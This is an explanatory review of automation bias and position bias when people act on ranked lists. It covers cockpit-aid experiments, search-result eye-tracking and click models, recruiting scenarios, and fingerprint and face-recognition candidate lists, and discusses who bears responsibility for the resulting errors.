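# Automation bias and responsibility when people act on AI-ranked search results

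## What is automation bias, and what is different about a ranked list?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying pilots in highly computerised cockpits, and researchers have since looked for it in hospitals, law and public administration.

Automation bias is relevant to a very common kind of software, which ranks options for a person, the user, to choose from. A search engine ranks web pages, hiring software ranks applicants, and a police database ranks the stored fingerprints or faces that most resemble the one under investigation. When the ranking is bad and the user chooses badly, it is often unclear how much the ranking determined the choice, whether the user could have corrected the error, and who should be held responsible. Responsibility could fall on the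 user, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its work and usually employs the user) or the provider (the company that developed the system and put it on the market).

The most cited definition of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. It applied the term to errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. The errors come in two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong system output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire. An omission error is missing something because the system did not show or flag it, as when a pilot overlooks a slow drift in altitude because no alarm sounds.

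Later writers mostly define automation bias as a tendency and treat the errors as its consequences. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, defines it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. This wider definition has the advantage of including users who never check the system's recommendations but make no mistakes as long as the system is right.

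### The flight-task experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who did the same simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The fullest description of the task is in Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA whose first study is evidently the same experiment.

Eighty undergraduates took part, one at a time, at a screen divided into four. In one quarter they used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took constant attention. Another showed a map, and they had to press a button each time their aircraft passed a marked point. A third showed gauges. When a gauge moved into the red, they had ten seconds to press the right button before it went back to normal. For half of the students, the last quarter displayed messages from an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and recommended responses.

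Each student faced 100 events over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each. For students with the aid, it gave the right prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for six. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so they could have caught every failure by checking those.

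Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (The discussion section of the NASA report lists the aided group's accuracy here as 65%, which contradicts the report's own average.) Since both groups faced identical events, the extra omission errors must come from having the aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and one student followed none. These commission errors have no comparison group because students without the aid received no instructions from it.

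Over all 100 events in the NASA report, the students with the computer aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aided group gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. The abstract of the 1999 article reports that the unaided group outperformed the aided one, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed. On these numbers, an organisation that cared only about the total would be right to install the aid. But the remaining mistakes fell where the aid had failed, which is where one would want a human to step in.

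Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a related simulation with pilots instead of students at a desktop computer. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco and received a false message that an engine was on fire. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire that they could check. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, but in a questionnaire afterwards the pilots wrote that such a message would not be enough on its own to diagnose a fire. Their expertise did not protect them, and people's accounts of their own checking seem to be a poor guide to whether they check.

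Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations. People save effort where they can, and they tend to slack off when they share a task, whether with a colleague or a computer. Some people also treat the computer as an authority. The student data give some support to the shared-task explanation. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with commission errors was about 0.6. Blind trust fits the data less well, because the students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they believed its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

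In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) use these competing explanations to distinguish weak from strong automation bias. The bias is weak when people follow the system without consulting evidence within easy reach that contradicts it, and strong when they follow the system after attending to that evidence. The explanations may also apply in different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group came to think that belief in the computer's superiority matters most when the contrary information is easy to see, and that attention and effort matter more when it is hard to get. This is relevant to lists because the contrary information is usually very hard to get.

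The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, finds evidence that automation bias, seen with cockpit computers in the 1990s, also affects AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The strength and persistence of the effect seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for what they do, so the 65% and 41% figures can't be assumed to hold in other settings.

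### Complacency and algorithm aversion

Automation complacency is too little monitoring of a system that seems to be working well. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and beginners showed it, and simple practice did not remove it. Complacency overlaps heavily with automation bias. The students who missed a gauge because the aid was silent were arguably complacent, and Jovchevski and colleagues think weak automation bias and complacency have much in common. The two differ most clearly in commission errors. A pilot who shuts down an engine because of a false fire message is using the system's output to make a decision, and may have been watching the display closely the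 whole time.

In algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake sometimes discount or avoid its advice, even when it demonstrably does better than they do. Jovchevski and colleagues trace the finding to experiments that Dietvorst and colleagues published in 2015, and they warn against treating over-reliance as the only way people misjudge machines. Any measure that makes users more suspicious of a system may therefore lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

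### What a ranked list adds

In an invented example, an employer receives 200 applications for a job, and 20 of the applicants are suitable. Software ranks all 200, and a recruiter reads only the top 10.

To make the list, the software gives each application a score, a number that estimates how well the person fits the job. It might base the score on words the application shares with the job description, or on patterns in the employer's past hiring. Then it sorts the applications by score, highest first. The last step is the cut-off, the rank below which the recruiter doesn't see or consider applications. The deployer may set it in the software, the screen may have room for only ten names, or the recruiter may just stop reading. Sorting also discards the size of the gaps between scores, so unless the interface displays the scores, the recruiter can't tell whether the top two applicants were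 nearly tied or far apart.

With a perfect ranking, all ten applications the recruiter reads come from suitable people, and another ten suitable people's applications go unread. With a random order, she would find one suitable applicant on average, and none about one time in three. Real software presumably falls between the two. Suppose it places four suitable applicants in the top ten. If the recruiter invites one of the six unsuitable ones because of the high rank, that is a commission error, which she can avoid by reading the ten applications carefully. Overlooking the other 16 suitable applicants, who are below the cut-off, is an omission error, which she can't avoid however carefully she reads those ten.

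A user given a single recommendation can accept or reject it. A ranking also determines which results she looks at, before she has judged any of them. In the flight task, the evidence against the aid was on the same screen. The evidence against the recruiter's ranking is spread over 190 applications she has not opened, which would take her nine and a half hours to read at three minutes each.

The flight aid could stay silent, but a sorting procedure always puts something first unless the provider sets a minimum score for inclusion. Without such a minimum, the software would produce a top ten even if all 200 applicants were unsuitable, and it would look just like the top ten from an excellent field. Similarly, if the person who left a fingerprint is not in the database, a search returns the strangers whose prints are most similar.

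According to Parasuraman and Manzey, as summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, however, automation bias is stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. A list of ten names lets the recruiter compare the alternatives and choose among them, so it should influence her less than a message telling her to invite one particular person. That seems right for the ten people listed, although eye-tracking studies of web search suggest that people do not look evenly even at the results on the page. The argument does not apply to the 190 people who are not on the list.

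The cut-off also makes it harder to decide what counts as automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues hold that automation bias requires contrary evidence that the user could have consulted. If two pilots follow the same wrong instruction, one may show the bias because his instruments visibly contradicted it, while the other may not because he had no other information. They also exclude errors that come from an unreasonable workload. By these criteria, the recruiter's omission can be classified differently depending on her circumstances. If she could have scrolled down and had the afternoon free, it can fairly be called automation bias. If the deployer had set the software to pass on only ten names, or had given her half an hour for the whole job, the ranking decided the outcome without any bias on her part. The outcome for the 16 applicants is the same in both cases, but the first explanation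 points to the recruiter and the second to the deployer.

### Measuring reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting a system's advice when it is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. Neither definition depends on why the person accepted or rejected the advice. A recruiter can over-rely on software in this sense even after studying an application for an hour, if they accept its wrong advice because they believe the same false claim that led to it.

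Counting how often people agree with a system does not show how much they rely on it, since they may have thought the same already. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way round this in 2023, which has become common. The participant judges a case alone, then sees the advice, then judges again. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, who used the method to study lay people sorting patients into three diseases, set out the four outcomes that count:

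| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

When the user's first judgement is wrong and the AI's advice is right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the user switches to the advice. When the first judgement is right and the advice is wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which the user keeps that judgement. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and a user who always followed right advice and rejected wrong advice would score 1 on each.

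Suppose the recruiter sorts 60 applications into suitable and unsuitable on her own, then sees how the software classified each one. They agree on 30, which are excluded because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, initial agreement is not a clear sign of reliance. In 20 of the other 30, she was wrong and the software was right, and she switches to its answer in 15. Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. In the remaining 10, she was right and the software was wrong, and she keeps her answer in 4, so her relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. She therefore under-relies on the software in a quarter of the cases where its advice would have helped her, and over-relies on it in six out of ten cases when she was right and it was wrong.

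On the 30 disputed applications, she would have had 10 right by ignoring the software and 20 by always following it. She had 19 right (15 plus 4), so the advice helped her a good deal, but using her own judgement left her with one fewer right than if she had always followed it. When the system is usually the better judge, blind obedience can look excellent on accuracy alone. It would also score 0 on relative self-reliance, and all ten people the software misjudged would bear the consequences.

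Published rates are also hard to compare because they use different denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received wrong advice without an explanation overrode it only 40% of the time. The 560 assessments in the first study include many in which the advice was right or the expert's first judgement was wrong. The rate must be higher than 7% among the cases where wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement, so the medical experts may have been more resistant than the other participants, but these two figures can't establish that.

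Both relative measures require a judgement the user made before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments collected one. People who use search rarely have one, because they search to find out what the options are. The recruiter would have to read all 200 applications before opening the ranking, and by then she would have no use for it. The measures also require advice to be either right or wrong, but a top ten with four suitable people is partly both. They also leave out cases where the user's first choice and the system's are both mistaken, which can easily happen with a long list of candidates. An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by showing different people the same items in different orders and comparing what they choose. This shows how order affects the group, but not which individuals would have chosen differently.

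### Four senses of "responsible"

If one of the 20 suitable applicants came 57th and never got an interview, that applicant is the affected person, the one the decision is about. Several people were responsible in the sense that they helped cause the rejection, because the recruiter stopped at ten, the deployer chose the software and the provider designed the score. Each is to blame only if they acted wrongly and can fairly be reproached, and theories of moral responsibility tie that to what the person knew or should have known and to what they were able to do. Jovchevski and colleagues associate weak automation bias with negligence, which is easier to attribute to a recruiter who had a free afternoon than to one who had only half an hour.

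A person can have to account for a decision they took no part in. The head of recruitment, for example, may owe the applicant an explanation without ever having seen the application. Legal liability is a separate question of whom a court can order to pay compensation or put things right. The law sometimes makes an employer liable for an employee's mistake even when the employer did nothing wrong.

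## How does the order of search results change what people choose?

Position bias is the effect of an item's place in a list, apart from its quality, on whether people see and choose it. It is hard to measure because a good search engine puts the best results first, and people would click those most often even if they ignored the order. *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) cites an analysis of Google traffic in which the top result drew 31% of clicks and the top five drew more than two-thirds. Those figures could come from people who follow the ranking blindly or from people who check every result and agree with the order.

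Researchers isolate the effect of order by changing it without telling the user. If the same page gets more clicks in first place than in fifth, people may not be looking as far as the fifth result. Or they may look that far but judge the page better when it is ranked first, which is called trust bias. Getting a recruiter to read further down the list would help if she was missing applications, but it would do little if she already read them all and still deferred to the ranking.

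### Swapping and reversing Google's results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell students who used Google to answer ten questions, such as where to find the tallest mountain in New York. The first phase kept Google's order and produced usable recordings of 29 students. The students looked at the first and second snippets (the title and few lines of text that describe each page) almost equally often, but clicked the first link far more. They looked much less at results below about the sixth, where the screen usually ended and they had to scroll.

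In the second phase, software between the students and Google reordered the results for some of them, and none of the students suspected it. Of the 16 with usable recordings, six saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped and five saw the whole page in reverse order. Other people judged which snippets were more relevant.

The evidence for trust bias comes from searches in which a student clicked exactly one of the top two links. With the results in Google's order, students clicked the first link in 19 of the 20 cases where judges preferred it, but clicked the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where judges preferred that one. With the top two swapped, students clicked the second link in 7 of the 17 cases where judges preferred it. Someone who went by relevance alone would pick the better link equally often in either position, so Joachims and colleagues concluded that trust in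 Google influenced the clicks.

The sample is very small. Six students made all 27 clicks in the normal condition, and the statistical test treats each click as independent. The judges disagreed on about one in six of the pairs where both had a preference. Inattention may also explain some of the result. In the first phase, students who clicked the first link had looked at the second one beforehand only 57% of the time, and the click counts appear to include searches where the student never looked at the second link. The study is good evidence of position bias, but weaker evidence that students preferred the first link to a better one they had read.

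Students who saw the reversed page responded to the poor order by reading more snippets and clicking lower down (at rank 4.03 on average, against 2.66 in the normal condition), but they still chose worse results. Among clicks in the top five, the chosen link had an average relevance rank of 3.27 according to the judges, where 1 is the most relevant, against 2.67 in the other two conditions. Joachims and colleagues called this a quality bias, meaning that people judge a result partly against the others on the page and so accept a weaker one when the list is poor. A recruiter may likewise invite the best of a weak top ten when she should have rejected all of them.

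*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) reported the same three conditions and a similar conclusion. Students strongly favoured higher links even when the snippets were less relevant. When the order was worse, students examined the results more carefully but still succeeded less often. All five researchers from the 2005 paper also worked on this one, so the two papers probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

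### Moving the right answer down the page

In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) chose a search query for each of 12 tasks, picked the best result, and placed it at rank 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 or 8. They had usable data from 18 people. Participants had to find a particular website in half of the tasks and a piece of information in the other half. The table gives the percentage of participants who looked at the best result, and the percentage who clicked it, on their first visit to the results page.

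| Rank of best result | Website tasks: looked | Website tasks: clicked | Information tasks: looked | Information tasks: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 78 | 94 | 89 |
| 2 | 89 | 83 | 94 | 33 |
| 4 | 72 | 39 | 89 | 17 |
| 5 | 56 | 33 | 44 | 17 |
| 7 | 56 | 33 | 39 | 6 |
| 8 | 56 | 22 | 22 | 0 |

In the information tasks, moving the best result from rank 1 to rank 4 hardly changed how many people looked at it (17 of the 18, then 16), but the number who clicked it fell from 16 to 3, a drop that inattention can't explain. Inattention explains much more at rank 8, where only four people looked at the best result. In the website tasks, where the snippet makes the right answer more obvious, 7 of the 13 people who saw the best result at rank 4 clicked it.

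When the best result was at rank 4 or lower, participants clicked the first result 46% of the time. Guan and Cutrell suspected that people discount their own sense of relevance and obey the search engine. A more charitable explanation is that a wrong click wastes only a few seconds. Participants could go back and try again, and a task ended only once they had found the right page. Trying the top result first may be a sensible way to search, even for someone who doubts that it is the best. Interviewing the wrong applicant wastes much more time, so people who have to make one final choice may defer to the ranking less than these participants did.

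### The replication in Germany

Schultheiß and colleagues repeated the design of Pan and colleagues with 25 students in Germany. Students who saw the results in reverse order spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the page, compared with 16.5 seconds for those who saw the normal order. Rank again strongly influenced where students looked, more than relevance did.

Schultheiß and colleagues concluded that the ranking still guides where students look, but that students choose mainly on relevance. Google's top result got about 80% of first clicks in its normal place, about 55% in second place and still about 50% at the bottom of the reversed page. In an earlier experiment by Keane and colleagues, the bottom result of a reversed page got only 10% of clicks, while the top one got 40%. Schultheiß and colleagues also compared how well relevance and position explained the clicks, using the F statistic,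 which is larger when a factor explains more of the variation. It was 33.7 for relevance and 8.3 for position.

That is a real difference from the 2007 result, though a drop from 80% to 50% is still a large effect of position. The students may also be unusual, because most of them were studying library and information management or a related subject, and may have taken courses on web search. The relevance ratings are a problem too, because the German students rated the results themselves after finishing each task, whereas Pan and colleagues used outside judges. Schultheiß and colleagues see this as an improvement, but a student who had just found the answer on a page had a reason to rate that page as relevant. This would make relevance seem to have influenced the student's clicks more than it did.

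### A model that separates attention from trust

Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, put attention and trust into one formula. In their model, a person clicks an item if they examine it and then judge it relevant:

P(click at rank k) = P(examine rank k) × P(judge the item relevant, once examined at rank k)

The judgement depends partly on whether the item really is relevant and partly on its rank. Write θₖ for the chance that the user examines rank k, and γ for the chance that the item is relevant. Once the user has examined the item, the chance that they judge it relevant is ε⁺ₖ if it really is relevant and ε⁻ₖ if it isn't. Then:

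P(click at rank k) = θₖ × [ε⁺ₖγ + ε⁻ₖ(1 − γ)]

An older and simpler version, the position-based model, sets ε⁺ₖ to 1 and ε⁻ₖ to 0 at every rank. In this model, people never misjudge an item they have examined, so position can only affect whether they examine it.

In a hypothetical search, the first result is irrelevant and the fifth is relevant. If 90% of users examine the first result and 40% of those judge it relevant and click it, it gets a click in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of searches. If only 30% examine the fifth and 85% of those judge it relevant and click it, it gets a click in 0.3 × 0.85 = 25.5% of searches. The irrelevant result gets more clicks because more people examine it, even though people who examine the relevant one are more than twice as likely to click it.

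Either of two changes would reverse this. If users examined the fifth result as often as the first, its click rate would rise to 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. If they stopped giving the first result credit for its rank, and only 10% of those who examined it judged it relevant, its click rate would fall to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. But an item below the cut-off has no chance of being clicked, however good the user's judgement, because the chance that users examine it, θₖ, is zero.

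Agarwal and colleagues estimated these quantities from Gmail and Google Drive search logs, each with millions of queries. The logs record only clicks, so they had to infer the rest. They started with a guess for every quantity and used the guesses to calculate, for each unclicked result, how likely the user was to have missed it or to have seen and rejected it. Then they revised the guesses to fit these probabilities, and repeated both steps until the estimates stabilized.

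People were about as likely to judge a relevant item favourably at rank 5 as at rank 1, but they were much more likely to judge an irrelevant item favourably when it was near the top. In these logs, trust bias mostly led people to accept bad items ranked high, a commission error in the terms used for cockpit errors. It seldom led them to reject good items ranked low once they had examined them, and the omission errors came from not examining those items.

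Nobody recorded where these users looked, so the split between attention and trust depends on the model being accurate. People searching their own email also tend to know what they are looking for and recognise it when they see it. In Guan and Cutrell's information tasks, by contrast, nearly everyone saw the best result at rank 4, but most of them didn't choose it. People probably rely on rank more when they can't easily tell from a snippet whether a result is good.

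### Do people believe higher-ranked results more?

If people think better of a result because it is ranked higher, they should rate it higher when asked. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2023) tested this in three online experiments with 3,196 participants. Each participant saw a mock search page with ten results for a question about Covid-19 and clicked the one they would use to answer it. The researchers put the accurate results in random order, so their rank carried no information about their quality.

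For accurate results, the odds of a click fell by 16% with each step down the page, so the odds at rank 10 were about a fifth of those at rank 1. Participants then rated one to three results for trustworthiness on a five-point scale, with each result highlighted in its place on the page. The ratings of accurate results did not vary with rank. Even when the researchers put an obviously false result among the top three, only 2.6% of the people who saw it clicked it, and participants rated false results 1.56 points lower than accurate ones.

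This counts against the idea that people treat rank as a sign of credibility, but it doesn't rule out trust bias in the click model, where the judgement is about relevance. Williams-Ceci and colleagues point out that the title of Pan and colleagues' paper refers to trust in Google's ranking, which affected how relevant the results seemed. A user can find ten medical websites equally credible and still expect the first to answer the question best. A rating question also makes people stop and think about a result, which they may not do before they click. Similarly, the pilots in the engine-fire simulation gave sensible answers in a questionnaire that didn't match what they had done in the cockpit.

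People probably go down the page until they find a result that is good enough. This was reasonable in these experiments, because nearly all the results were accurate and people lost very little by stopping early.

In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) studied people making their own choices in real software. They analysed about ten million recommendations of academic articles, which users of the digital library Sowiport and the reference manager JabRef received in lists of six. For about half of the recommendations, the software shuffled the list first. Without position bias, every rank in the shuffled lists should have had about the same click rate. The click rate for the top rank was 53% higher than expected on Sowiport and 87% higher on JabRef.

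Relevance also affected what users clicked. On Sowiport, articles picked at random from the whole collection got about a tenth as many clicks as the ranked recommendations. Wherever the shuffle placed the article that the software had rated most relevant, that article got more clicks than other articles at the same rank, by 29% on average. Some users evidently read all six recommendations and picked the most relevant one.

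Collins and colleagues describe this boost from relevance as about equal at every rank, which helps show whether position affects what users look at or what they believe about an item. If users strongly trusted the top item because of its rank, relevance should make less difference there, because even a poor article in first place would get many clicks. A similar boost at every rank fits better with position mostly affecting which items users look at. This evidence is suggestive at best, however, because the article the software rates most relevant may not be the most relevant to the user, and the study recorded only 12,543 clicks. Collins and colleagues also mention an experiment by Teppan and Zanker that encouraged people to examine the list closely. In that experiment, an item's position mattered less than how desirable it was.

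The evidence that rank directs attention is strong and consistent. Trust bias appears in some studies but is weak or absent in others, and the clearest evidence for it comes from small samples of people looking up facts they did not know. Someone reading a list of ten applicants may therefore be able to correct much of the ranking's effect by reading carefully.

### Search rankings and opinions

Search rankings can also shift people's opinions towards the side whose pages rank highest. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson named this the search engine manipulation effect in 2015, after experiments in which undecided voters researched candidates on a mock search engine. When pages that favoured one candidate were at the top, voters' preferences moved towards that candidate.

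The worry that a search company could swing an election usually comes from these experiments. An experiment with one search session can't establish that, because real voters also hear from friends, newspapers and the other campaign. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from rank itself. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) describe it as a tendency to trust the majority viewpoint in the results, which is a different mechanism from trusting a page because of its rank. Someone who reads only the top few pages of a slanted ranking reads mostly one side, and may change their mind because of the content of those pages, without treating rank as evidence. To test whether rank itself persuades people, an experimenter would need to have everyone read the same pages in different orders.

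Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed data from Aslett and colleagues, who had found that searching online to check a false news article can make people more likely to believe it. The data contain 765 queries about misleading articles, and 354 (46%) came from people who ended up believing the article. The sites in those people's results had an average score of 82.9 from NewsGuard, a service that rates the reliability of news sites, compared with 87.3 for people who recognised the article as false.

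People who believed the false article had also used more words from its headline in their queries. Such queries tend to bring up other unreliable pages that use the same words, so the users partly caused the bad rankings themselves. The data are observational, and the link may exist because careful people both search better and judge better. They also don't include which results people opened, so the effect of order within each page is unknown.

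### Rankings that learn from clicks

Many search engines use clicks to improve their rankings, so position bias in those clicks can affect the order of later results. The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring, which divides the clicks at each rank by the chance that users examined that rank. In the invented case above, 1,000 searches would produce 360 clicks on the irrelevant first result and 255 on the relevant fifth one. Dividing by the chances of examination, 0.9 and 0.3, gives 400 and 850, which puts the relevant result ahead.

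The correction accounts for attention but not for trust. This irrelevant result should score zero but still scores 400, because people who examined it judged it too generously, and no division can turn its 360 clicks into zero. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that no estimator of this kind can correct for trust bias. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier added a second discount for ranks where users tend to approve of irrelevant items. In a test on live Gmail searches, with about 100 million queries for each version, this raised the share of searches that ended in a click by 0.33% compared with correcting for attention alone. The gain is small, but trust bias may have a larger effect where people are less sure what they want.

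The Music Lab experiments of 2006 show how strong this feedback can be among human users. Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets. In one experiment, people in most of the markets saw how often others had downloaded each song, but the songs were arranged randomly on a grid. In another, the most downloaded songs came first in a list. With the ranked list, the markets differed more in which songs succeeded, and the gap between hits and failures was wider.

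Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* as a human benchmark for their experiments on AI models. They tested which better predicted a song's later popularity, the choices of the first few users in that market or the song's appeal to people who saw no download counts. The early choices were the better predictor only when the songs were listed by popularity. The switch from a grid to a list may have contributed, so the result does not isolate position bias.

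A separate reanalysis of the Music Lab data, cited by Hashemi and colleagues, found that songs' popularity came closer to their underlying appeal as more people made their choices. Every song stayed available, so listeners could still find good ones near the bottom. Hiring software that learns from an employer's past interviews may be unable to correct its mistakes this way, because the employer never finds out how good the applicants below the cut-off were.

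## Do examiners over-rely on fingerprint and face search results?

People who search the web can skip the lower results, so it is hard to tell whether rank changes their judgement or only what they look at. Fingerprint examiners often have to judge every result. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) compares it with the prints in a database and returns a candidate list, which ranks the possible matches by similarity. An examiner then compares each candidate with the crime-scene print and decides whether the same finger made both. Face recognition software produces candidate lists from photographs in much the same way.

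An examiner who relied too much on the ranking might identify the wrong person because the software listed that person first, or dismiss the right person because it listed them tenth.

### The fingerprint experiment

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested this on 23 working examiners, all qualified to appear in court as experts. The examiners received the researchers' candidate lists as part of their normal work, through software for comparing prints remotely, and took them for real cases. They might have behaved differently if they had known they were in a study of bias.

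The researchers took 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality and the print that matched each one. They searched a database of just over 3,000 sets of fingerprints to produce a candidate list for each mark, with 10 candidates for half of the marks and 20 for the rest. Then they made five versions of each list. They left the matching print out of one version. In the others, they placed it first, high on the list (second of 10 or third of 20), low on the list (eighth of 10 or fifteenth of 20) or last.

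Each examiner received one version for each mark, so different examiners saw the same pair of prints at different ranks. This produced 23 × 160 = 3,680 lists and, at an average of 15 candidates per list, 55,200 comparisons. About half of the lists contained the match. The examiners had to record an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result for every candidate, even after finding a match. In the click model's terms, the chance of examining each rank was 1, so position could only affect how carefully they looked at a print and how they judged it.

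### Missed matches and false identifications

The examiners missed 502 of the 1,832 matching prints (27.4%), either by excluding them or by calling them inconclusive.

| Position of the matching print | Matches missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.20% |
| High | 28.30% |
| Low | 31.25% |
| Bottom | 26.32% |

These differences are small enough to be chance (p = 0.34). The examiners did about equally well with matches at the top and bottom of the list, and they failed to identify more than a quarter of the matches ranked first. If they had simply trusted the ranking, they would have missed few matches at the top and many at the bottom.

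Dror and Wertheim still conclude from the comparison times that position affected these decisions. Examiners spent longer on the matching print when it was at the top, and they made more errors in shorter comparisons. When they compared quickly, they were more likely to miss a match lower down than one at the top, but this gap closed as they took longer. The published coefficients imply that it reversed slightly in the longest comparisons, which would explain why the four positions look so similar overall.

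This is weaker evidence than a difference in miss rates. The researchers controlled the position of each print, but the examiners chose how long to spend on it. Dror and Wertheim acknowledge that the link between time and errors may not be causal. The first comparison may also take longer because the examiner is still getting to know the crime-scene mark. In another experiment in the same report, with new prints and the same four positions, position had no significant overall effect on misses (p = 0.88) or comparison times (p = 0.30).

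False identifications were much rarer (49, or 0.09% of all comparisons), but most were at the first two ranks. Of the 49, 37 came from lists on which the examiner had identified more than one candidate. A list could contain only one true match, so the examiner may have clicked the wrong button. The other 12, about one for every 300 lists, were also concentrated near the top.

The clustering could also arise without bias. The software ranks prints by similarity, so the wrong candidates near the top are the easiest to mistake for a match, even for an examiner who ignores rank. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners also made false identifications on lists where the true match was further down, and that someone who went by similarity alone would have chosen the true match. But an examiner who fails to recognise the true match can still mistake a similar print for it. There were only four such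 errors on the 20-candidate lists, and all four came from lists with more than one identification, so the examiner may have found the true match as well.

A second experiment provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers shuffled some of the lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity. The 31 false identifications again clustered near the top, and on the ten-candidate lists they were more common when the order was shuffled. This suggests that a high rank attracts some errors, but 31 cases are too few to establish how strong the effect is.

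### Why a search can return a convincing wrong person

A database of 3,000 people is unlikely to contain a stranger whose print looks almost identical to the crime-scene mark. Large police databases hold tens of millions of prints. Suppose that the false-match rate, the chance that images of two different people are similar enough for the software to report a match, is one in a million. A search of 40 million images would then be expected to produce

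40,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 40 lookalikes,

even when the culprit is not in the database. At the same rate, a search of 3,000 images would produce 0.003 lookalikes, or one in every 330 searches or so.

If the culprit is in the large database and the search finds him, 41 people pass the threshold and 40 of them are innocent. If there is only an even chance that he is in it, the search still returns an average of 40 innocent people but finds him only half the time, so about one in 80 of the people it reports is guilty. The culprit will often score higher than the lookalikes, so the top candidate is more likely to be guilty than the others. But when the culprit is not in the database, the top candidate is innocent. These figures are illustrative, and real false-match rates depend on image quality and how strict the software's threshold is.

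The same resemblance would be much stronger evidence against someone the police already suspected for other reasons. If they compare one innocent suspect with the image, the chance of a false match is one in a million. A search makes 40 million comparisons and keeps the closest, so a close resemblance is much less surprising.

For this reason, Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners need to require more similarity before they declare a match from a large database. They found no guidance on how to do this from the profession's main bodies or from dozens of laboratories they looked at. As an example, they cite the FBI's wrong identification of the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. His print was remarkably similar to the one from the investigation, and it took a search of tens of millions of prints to find it.

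### How well people read lists of faces

Australian passport staff use face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) based a test on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

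| Group | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The review staff scored slightly below the 50% that someone would have got by answering "not there" every time, although they did find some of the applicants. They check an average of 60 candidate lists a day at work, but those who had been in the job longer were no more accurate. Individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85%. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* covers how to select staff for this work.

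Ageing made the task harder, since the two photographs of an adult applicant were almost ten years apart on average. But participants also did badly when the applicant was not on the list, which ageing can't explain. White and colleagues think the software found strangers who were easier to confuse with the applicant than those researchers had picked by hand from smaller collections in earlier tests. In one such test, by Bruce and colleagues, people made errors on about 30% of lists of ten faces.

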